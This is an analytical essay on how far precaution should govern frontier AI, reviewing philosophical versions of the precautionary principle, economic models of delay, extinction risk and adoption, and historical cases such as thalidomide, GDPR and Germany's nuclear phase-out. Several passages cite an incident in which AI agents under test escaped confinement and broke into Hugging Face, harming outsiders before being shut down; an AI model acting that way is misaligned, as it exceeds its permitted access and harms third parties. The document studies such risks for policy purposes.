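In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel treats the principle as a rule with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same rule, with the same settings, does not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring cheaper precautions among those that are consistent.

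Suppose the rule is to prevent any catastrophe for which scientists can describe a plausible mechanism. A national ban on frontier training fails the consistency test if there is an equally plausible mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe, such as moving the work to a country with worse security. A duty to monitor internal tests probably passes, because it is hard to describe how monitoring could cause a catastrophe. Efficiency then favours monitoring over stopping the tests, if monitoring works well enough. This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, since a precaution can have costs and risks of its own without triggering the rule. There is still plenty of room to argue over which mechanisms are plausible, and someone who dislikes a result can adjust the rule's settings until the result changes.

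Sunstein himself proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" to repair the precautionary principle. It applies when the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it. Regulators should then try to eliminate the worst case, while considering the cost and checking that they don't create another catastrophe. He later added that people may reasonably pay for a margin of safety against catastrophe, much as they buy insurance. So the precautionary principle's best-known critic accepts a narrow form of it for the kind of risk that worries people most about AI.

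Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives the most precise account of when to focus on the worst case. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious to follow all the time, since it would rule out even crossing a road. Gardiner takes the conditions under which it is reasonable from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, the options they reject must have unacceptable worst outcomes, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that no one can block a decision by inventing a catastrophe.

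Sunstein has complained that the rule becomes almost trivial under such strict conditions, since few people would take a grave risk for gains they barely value. But whether the conditions hold is seldom obvious, and people who disagree about AI tend to dispute different conditions.

### Gardiner's conditions and advanced AI

One choice is whether to let developers build more capable models as fast as they can or hold them back until they can show that people will stay in control.

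The case for maximin is fairly good on probabilities, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to work out how often people permanently lose control of advanced AI. Some experts offer percentages anyway, but Gardiner's condition requires only good reason to discount them heavily. The usual objection is that even a rough estimate contains information that it is wasteful to ignore. The condition fits familiar harms much less well, because a developer can run an agent through the same security test a thousand times and count how often it breaks the rules.

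Almost everyone agrees that a permanent loss of control would be unacceptable, but people disagree about how bad the worst outcome of caution could be. If careful developers hold back while careless ones continue, the world may lose control of AI anyway, perhaps sooner. Governments that fear a rival's weapons may also find restraint intolerable. Maximin is little help when both options could end in disaster. This objection is strong against one company stopping alone but much weaker against a halt that binds every developer, so a person's view of this condition may depend on whether they think a general agreement is possible.

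How realistic the worst case is depends on how many steps it requires and how many of them people have already seen. In the Hugging Face incident, several steps that had been speculative, such as escape from confinement, actually happened. But OpenAI shut the agents down, and no one has seen AI agents resist a determined effort to stop them permanently. Sceptics see a large gap between a break-in at one company and a catastrophe for humanity. Others reply that if people wait to see the last step as well, the proof will come too late.

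The deepest disagreement is about the benefits that precaution would forgo. Rawls's condition is plausible for people who already have enough and would gain only luxuries by gambling, but much less plausible for someone with an incurable disease, or for a poor country that hopes AI will give it doctors and teachers it cannot afford to train. Such people don't have an acceptable minimum to fall back on, and they could die without those benefits.

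Supporters of caution usually answer that they want to delay these benefits, not give them up. If a two-year delay prevented a permanent disaster, humanity would still receive nearly all of AI's benefits, but people who died during those two years would miss them. Whether the delay is justified therefore depends partly on whether one considers humanity over centuries or the people alive now, and Gardiner's conditions don't settle that.

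How well Gardiner's rule fits also depends on the size of the precaution. A delay of a few weeks would forgo few enough benefits to set aside easily, but it may do nothing to rule out the worst case. A permanent worldwide ban might rule it out, but would forgo enormous benefits. The rule best fits a precaution in between, such as a temporary halt at a dangerous level of capability, provided that developers can use the time to make the systems controllable. If more time wouldn't help, the halt would have to become permanent, and the condition about benefits would be much harder to meet.

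### False alarms and missed dangers

Kaivanto avoids maximin and instead counts a regulator's mistakes, which are either false alarms (stopping something harmless) or missed dangers (allowing something harmful). Opponents of precaution in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle", which would require officials to assess and address the effect of every new rule on innovation. An industry group first proposed it in 2013, and the OECD notes that it has no basis in the treaties comparable to that of the precautionary principle. Many people assume that a government has to choose between the two principles.

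Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. Weak precaution requires a regulator to count the full harm from missed dangers even when the science is uncertain. The weak innovation principle requires the same regulator to count the full harm from false alarms, including the loss of useful products. A sensible decision takes both into account. The principles conflict only when one side treats the mistake it most wants to avoid as infinitely bad. Blackwelder's version of the precautionary principle treats missed dangers this way. In a 2019 paper, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, comes close to treating false alarms this way by insisting that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. Permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default, likewise puts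 the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it.

In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should compare how likely the evidence is to come from a dangerous system with how likely it is to come from a harmless one, and step in if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the chance that the system is harmless times the harm from a false alarm, divided by the chance that it is dangerous times the harm from missing the danger. If there is a 10% chance of danger, and missing it does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 50), or 0.18. Because this is below 1, the regulator should sometimes step in even though the evidence points mildly towards safety.

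Whether it makes sense to wait for test results depends on how good the tests are. Suppose dangerous systems score on average two standard deviations higher on a safety test than harmless ones. With the best cut-off, the regulator would stop 97% of the dangerous systems and 44% of the harmless ones. If the gap were only half a standard deviation, it would stop more than 99.9% of both. The test would hardly ever change the decision, so the regulator might as well stop the system at once, as weak precaution recommends. If false alarms were much worse than missed dangers, the regulator should, by the same reasoning, let the system through at once. Between these extremes, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

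When the science is poor, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on how bad people think each mistake would be. This may explain why the argument over AI is so polarised. Two people who distrust the available safety tests can reason in the same way and reach opposite conclusions, because one is more afraid of a catastrophe and the other of missing out on a cure.

The model also deals with Sunstein's problem, because it counts any danger that a precaution creates as one of the precaution's costs. But the regulator has to specify the precaution first, since a six-week delay and a ban have very different costs. Even then, the method may not work for frontier models. Kaivanto concludes that it suits specific uses of AI but not general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the good and bad uses whose costs the calculation needs. The two principles are therefore compatible in theory,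 but people will go on disputing the numbers for the most capable models. Economists have tried to estimate some of these numbers by modelling how much risk is worth taking.

### Watching closely and reacting fast

Some critics would rather improve the evidence than decide what to do without it. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the engineer and blogger prof serious (2026) accepts binding safety rules where engineers understand how something might fail, but objects to rules based on conjecture about what AI might one day do. Such rules, he argues, can restrict the experiments that would show whether the fear was justified, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify them. They can also shape a young technology's design in ways that outlast the rules, and may protect established companies from newcomers. Worst of all, politicians may feel they have dealt with AI and stop looking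 for its less dramatic harms.

He proposes an observatory with technical staff, access to data, and reports of incidents and near misses. It would have a direct route to authorities that could quickly restrict a use or order changes to a system. In 2024, the AEI report made a related case for rules for specific applications over general ones, arguing that frameworks built for older kinds of AI fit language models poorly.

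The point about preserving uncertainty is a good argument against a ban on research, but a much weaker one against a duty to test models or disclose the results, since such a duty would produce the evidence prof serious wants. An observatory would also need a rule that applies before any harm occurs, because it can work only if companies hand over data and report near misses. He and the supporters of weak precaution therefore disagree less than their language suggests.

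They disagree about harms that leave no time to react. The Hugging Face incident supports each side to some extent. Warning signs appeared weeks beforehand, so an alert observatory with access to OpenAI could have acted on a near miss. The company reacted only after the attack was over, which was harmful but not disastrous, because Hugging Face could repair its systems. But no authority can recall a dangerous model's weights once thieves have copied them, and even a swift response to a pandemic begins after people have caught the disease.

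Evidence that arrives slowly can be as much of a problem as harm that spreads quickly. The European Environment Agency, whose case studies the OECD summarises, found that by the time there was strong proof of harm, the damage had usually spread well beyond what people first noticed. It also observed that companies often change a technology before that proof is available, and can then claim the new version is safe. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an observatory might finish studying one model just as everybody moves to the next.

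One way to decide whether to take precautions or to watch and react is to consider how easily people could undo a mistake. In November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, took this approach in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk uses of AI move faster and demand stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Watching and reacting is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because its maker can correct it the next day, but risky for a system that its maker may be unable to switch off.

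## How much caution do economic models recommend?

When nobody can undo a mistake, it may be better to wait even if acting now looks good on average. In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to allow a new AI system. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and brings a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance that it does permanent damage of 60. Allowing it now is worth 9 − 6, or 3, on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8, but by then tests will have shown whether the system is safe. The government can then allow it only if it is, which makes waiting worth 90% of 8, or 7.2, on average.

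The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about building on unspoilt land. Whoever builds today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. That chance has a value (4.2 in the example), even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

All of the gain from waiting comes from the information. If the government learns nothing during the year, it ends up allowing the system anyway, for an average of 7.2 − 6, or 1.2, which is less than it would get by allowing the system at once. The tests don't have to be perfect. If they never flag a safe system as dangerous, waiting is better as long as they would catch more than 30% of dangerous ones. The case for waiting also depends on the damage being permanent. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done only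 5 worth of damage, allowing it at once would be worth 8.5, which is more than waiting could achieve.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how many years a society should use an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones admits that he made up the risk figure.

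One more year of AI use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but adds a chance *δ* of extinction. If *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, the society should continue while *δ* × *v* is less than *g* and stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*. Population size and the weight people give to the future cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

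American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year, so *v* is 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, which is more than *v*, so the society should start using the AI. At a risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, which is less than *v*, so the society should never start. Nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk of extinction from a 2% one, so this version of the model is of little use for actual decisions.

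As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises until it reaches the stopping point. How soon this happens depends on a measure of risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, while at γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% differ greatly between the two cases.

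| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones then supposes that all the danger comes at the moment the society switches the AI on, and works out the highest risk worth taking. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited wealth, a result he finds unappealing. But if γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. In that case, if wellbeing today is 6, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. People whose incomes would otherwise not grow would accept a one-in-seven risk of death for an immediate jump to 7. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring about half of that gain without the AI, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

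If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises from 7% to 30%. Rich people gain little from more consumption but a lot from another year of life. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". If people also give more weight to the future, the limit rises to 91%. Without the longer lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the limit from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value.

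Jones's model can justify taking a 90% chance of extinction, so it deserves some suspicion. It assumes that society must either take the AI now, at a fixed risk, or permanently give up the longer lives AI could bring. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. A blog post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause to his model. In an August 2025 correction, its author reported that fixing an error in the code made some pause optimal in cases where the original table had shown none.

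Caution can also take the form of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and calculates how much a generation that cares only about itself should spend to make it safer. His baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which is removable. Spending a year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of national income every year for the decade. Spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of his cases, and the exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. The effectiveness of the spending is a guess, so the 15.8% is too. But spending at least 1% of income doesn't require anyone to accept slower progress, so people who disagree about a pause could still agree on it.

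### Start slowly, then speed up

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous, whereas the society in Jones's models knows the risk from the start. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster strikes at a random date. The damage in each sector using the technology is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

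Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In the model's numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Under the model's formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance that disaster strikes soon, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the lasting damage.

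The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first. Adoption then speeds up, because each time the chance of disaster halves, the amount of damage worth risking roughly doubles. A fall from 4% to 2% makes adoption worthwhile in many more sectors than a fall from 16% to 8%.

In the example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows full adoption partly because the technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. Also, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a delay loses little of the technology's value. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, starting a year later loses only 0.2% of the total. Adoption should still begin sooner when the technology improves faster, with the first sector switching after about 9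 years rather than 18. And in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement doesn't slow adoption.

These dates depend too heavily on the model's assumptions to serve as a timetable. The model only works if growth stays below the discount rate, so it cannot describe the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. It also assumes that the new technology keeps improving while nobody uses it. In practice, developers fund much of their research with revenue from customers, so a 40-year wait for full adoption would slow the technology's improvement as well as its spread.

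Firms adopt too fast in the model because they don't bear all of the damage. Suppose a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output, but the firms there would bear only half of that. In the slower-growth example, they would switch in about year 29, although waiting until about year 40 would be best for society. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

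A tax on each sector equal to the damage its firms ignore would correct both mistakes, if the government knew enough to set it. A single tax rate for all sectors would delay adoption but could not change the order in which they adopt the technology. A government without the knowledge to set separate rates can still help by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of a nuclear plant, which should not use AI until people have shown that they can control it in safer industries.

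### Learning only by using it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting helps because evidence of danger arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not how a generation of students will study once they all have one. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave after years of use.

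His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses AI. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period but causes damage of 3 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 40%, using AI for one period loses 0.2 on average, so a government that could learn nothing from it would refuse. But full use is certain to reveal any harm. There is a 60% chance that AI is safe and brings another 0.9 in the second period, which adds 0.54 on average. If the government can withdraw AI when it proves harmful, full adoption is worth 0.34. It remains worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm.

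The result is more mixed if adoption is permanent. With a 30% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere at once. One that can learn from use should start with 59% of the economy, so that it can stop there if things go wrong. With a 35% chance of harm, the first government would reject AI altogether, and the second should start with 46%. The possibility of learning makes an optimist more careful and a pessimist more willing to try. (Gans's 2024 draft contains algebraic slips in two of its solutions, so these figures come from working through its stated payoffs.)

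Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms that mainly concern him, which are lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. These are serious, but a society can survive a few years of them and respond. His argument fails for a harm that destroys the ability to respond, because people then cannot use in the second period what they learned in the first.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also recommends small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause. In the opening example, the government could let a tenth of users have the system in the first year and everyone else in the second. This is better than releasing it to everyone at once only if the trial has more than a 30% chance of exposing a real danger. In Gans's model, a trial of that size would have a 10% chance. A small experiment is therefore worthwhile when investigators watch it closely enough to learn far more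 than its size would suggest. They may not learn enough from a quiet release to a few customers.

### Speed limits and safety research

Newer models allow for both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that expands a technology step by step and cannot reverse a step. The firm learns both from expanding and from the passage of time, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to expand than society would like, because it ignores some of the harm or captures more than its share of the gains.

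The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how eager it is, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that does best in the worst case, and show that an adaptive speed limit does. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, forbids the firm to go further, and revises the limit as evidence comes in. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit, the regulator needn't interfere, because an over-eager firm that holds back probably has a good reason. Unlike the other policies that do equally well in the worst case, this one never gives the regulator an incentive to abandon it later.

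This is a strong argument for a particular kind of rule, but it doesn't determine how strict the rule should be. Two regulators with different fears would both choose a speed limit, but one might set it at zero. Both would also need to measure how far a developer had gone and enforce an absolute limit.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer, which is the usual reason for wanting to slow frontier AI. Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this benefit depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and researching safety. Some danger comes from each advance in capability, and some from each month of running an existing model. Slowing down doesn't reduce the first kind of danger and increases the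 second, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make the models safe.

The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include a 75% chance of permanently losing control if development goes at full speed. A regulator wants to cap the danger in any month but delay no milestone by more than 12 months, because a rival might catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it may take at most 30. To keep the final model under the cap, safety research must cut its danger 57-fold, which means halving it almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the developer's computing power, this takes about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as this assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

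Stopping capability research at the start and putting everything into safety can work. The developer later follows its original research path, but behind schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a one-year delay, work that would have taken half of that power takes only an eighth, and safety research can continue with some of the rest. In one version, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% risk of permanently losing control would still exceed the limit of about 5% that Jones finds for people with γ at 2 who expect fast growth but not longer lives.

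Gan concedes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The timing of the research may also matter. Bryan and Teodoridis wrote in 2024 that there was growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret. If so, limiting the size of models could hold back the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

Some economists see a case for speeding up. According to Jones's 2025 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face grave risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. If so, it may be best to grow faster and get through this period sooner. This argument is plausible if most of the danger comes from staying at the present stage, but weak if it comes from the next advance.

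### The assumptions behind the advice

The first assumption is about how people learn of AI's dangers. Frontier developers can discover some dangers before release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Other effects, such as those on schools and elections, show up only in use. One danger may therefore justify keeping an AI system in the laboratory for a long time, while another may justify releasing the same system early and watching it closely. The Hugging Face test also harmed outsiders, so learning in the laboratory isn't always as safe as the models assume.

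The harm from delay also varies. Delay does little harm in Acemoglu and Lensman's fast-growth case, but a great deal to someone who will die before a cure arrives. In Jones's models, the loss depends on whether a society that refuses AI today can still have it later. His highest figures for acceptable risk apply to a permanent ban, but not directly to most proposals for caution about AI, which would delay it.

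The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. If nobody studies the systems during a pause, it resembles the wasted year in the opening example, and in Gan's model it may be worse, because existing AI models keep running. Anyone who proposes a pause should be able to say what people will have learned or fixed by the end of it.

Finally, these models mostly leave out rivals. Jones and Gans each describe a single decision for all of society, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator faces a single firm. Acemoglu and Lensman have many firms, but one government can tax or restrain them all. Gan includes a rival only as a fixed deadline. If only one country follows this advice, it may therefore gain less from waiting than these models predict.

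## What did cautious rules cost and prevent in other technologies?

Calculating how cautious to be about AI requires estimates of the losses a delay causes and the danger it removes, and nobody has these for frontier models. Studies of older technologies can supply some. To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They also see the losses more easily than the benefits, because records include a power station that closed but not an accident that a rule prevented.

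### Drug approval after thalidomide

Around 1960, many pregnant women took a sedative called thalidomide. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. The paper credits the American response, the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, with laying the foundation of modern drug safety.

But an older law had already protected most Americans. It let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) block a new drug within 180 days if its maker had not shown that it was safe, and the FDA used this power to keep thalidomide off the market. Some American doctors still received the drug because companies could hand out experimental medicines with little supervision. The 1962 amendments closed that gap by giving the FDA control over clinical trials. They also removed the 180-day limit and required companies to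 prove that a new drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The disaster is therefore good evidence for requiring proof of safety before sale, but weak evidence for much of what the 1962 law added.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how much the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. This comparison could mislead, because introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the size of the market and the number of drugs already invented. With later market figures, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. He attributed the whole shortfall,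 about 25 a year, to the amendments.

Losing 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them were useful, so Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it, and checked the result against experts' evaluations of the drugs. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he put the cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

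Critics offered other explanations for the decline. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, and thalidomide may have frightened companies and doctors into caution even without a new law. Peltzman's equation rests on only 15 yearly observations, too few to rule out these explanations. His own comparison with Britain suggests a smaller effect. The ratio of new American drugs to new British ones fell by 54% between 1960–61 and 1966–71, whereas his equation implies a 66% fall for the later period. He had already argued that the British figures were also too low, because British firms that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy the FDA too.

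The rising cost of developing a drug is similarly hard to attribute to the amendments. By 1976 it had reached about $24 million, 10 to 20 times what it was in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. But Reason magazine reports that Peltzman attributed only a doubling of the cost to the amendments.

The larger gap is that the 1973 paper doesn't cover drug safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. So it can't show whether supervised trials prevented another disaster like thalidomide, and the harm from one such disaster could outweigh many years of a 5–10% tax.

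A recent working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, examines the effects of faster FDA approval. After 2017, easier rules for generic drug manufacturers brought more competitors and lower prices, and consumers gained more than they lost from weaker incentives to invent. The quick approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had even larger net benefits. Companies ran some steps in parallel that they normally take one after another, but the vaccines still went through large trials, so this evidence supports speeding up the regulator more than it supports removing it.

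### European privacy law and mobile apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave people rights over their personal data, such as having it erased, and tightened the rules on consent. Companies that break it can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their annual revenue, whichever is larger. The law applies to anyone who handles the data of EU residents, including an individual programmer in India who offers a free torch app.

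*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect, up from about 100,000 a quarter well before then. About a third of the store's apps left around that time, though together they accounted for only about 3% of usage.

The more serious loss, if the study is right, came from apps that nobody launched. New launches fell by 47%, and the usage of each new generation of apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45%. The law therefore seems to have removed future hits and failures at nearly the same rate. If developers had been able to tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped only the unpromising ones, and users would have lost little. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus from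 apps would eventually be 32% lower. That estimate assumes that success is completely unpredictable, which is a little too strong, because the number of apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by only 40%.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it began the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total on its store barely changed that spring.

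The usual way to settle such a dispute is to compare places where the GDPR applied with places where it didn't. Janßen and colleagues did this and found no difference. Within a year, 42% of apps from EU developers had disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% of those from six distant countries, including Japan and India. They infer that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same pattern. The apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates than those that stayed, which a purge of outdated apps would explain at least as well as the GDPR.

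The evidence on new apps is stronger. Launches also halved on Apple's store, which Google's policies cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. But launches began to fall in the second half of 2017. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or something else may have discouraged them.

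The law's benefits are harder to find in these figures. The share of new apps asking for privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues accept that their estimate leaves out any social value of privacy that consumers don't notice. The 32% is therefore an estimate of the loss caused by the law, and a reader who values privacy highly could accept it and still support the GDPR.

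### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany had 17 nuclear reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. After large protests, the government closed eight of them within months and returned to an earlier plan to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, asked what replaced the electricity from Germany's closed nuclear plants. They used hourly data for 2010 to 2017 to train a machine learning program to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions. They then ran it with and without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap. This is easy to miss in the national figures because German coal output stayed roughly level over the period. Without the closures, the rapid growth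 of wind and solar power would have reduced it.

The economists put the cost at $12 billion a year. More than 70% of it came from deaths caused by air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). Dividing that share of the cost by the number of deaths gives a value of at least $7.6 million per death, somewhat less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The total therefore depends heavily on the value the economists placed on a life and on their estimate of the number of deaths.

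The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) is more cautious. It replaces the $12 billion figure with a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

The main dispute is about the accidents that the closures may have prevented. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile. At an assumed cost of €200 billion per major accident, the closures would break even only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had roughly a 1.5% to 4% chance of one each year. That seems far too high for reactors that had run for decades without a major accident, though if an accident would cost ten times as much, the break-even probability would be a tenth as high.

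The comparison with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors is also uncertain. If the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar power, some of that growth would not have happened without it, and the phase-out did less harm than estimated. But most of the objections concern the size of the harm, and it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the phase-out did net harm. Germany reduced a small chance of a disaster by accepting a steady number of deaths that nobody could trace to the decision. The policy was still popular, with 81% of residents in favour in a 2015 survey.

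### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have defied it.

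The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most work resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments as too dangerous. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines with four levels of laboratory security. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, though companies generally said they would follow them.

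Later evidence was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In a high-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

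The evidence on the drawbacks of the recombinant DNA rules is historical, with no statistical model like those for apps or power plants. The pause on research lasted seven months, and the strict guidelines lasted two and a half years. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory because it needed a more secure facility. Its rival Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover. Genentech made the insulin first, and bacterial insulin was on sale by 1982. It is hard to argue that caution crippled the field, though without it patients might have had some treatments a year or two sooner.

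James Watson, who had signed the letter, later considered the episode an overreaction. Defenders reply that nobody knew this in 1974, and that visible restraint helped keep Congress from passing stricter laws. Others complain that the scientists focused on laboratory containment, a question they could answer, and left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Both sides can agree that the caution was temporary, and that researchers used the time to do the experiments that made it unnecessary.

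### How often are alarms false?

These cases might be unusual, so we also need to know how often regulators act against dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on early warnings, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and accepted only four as such. In 1971 American farmers planted too much maize because officials expected a blight to return. In 1976 the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some died as a result of the campaign. The other two cases are the restrictions on saccharin, a sweetener wrongly suspected of causing cancer in people, and on food irradiation.

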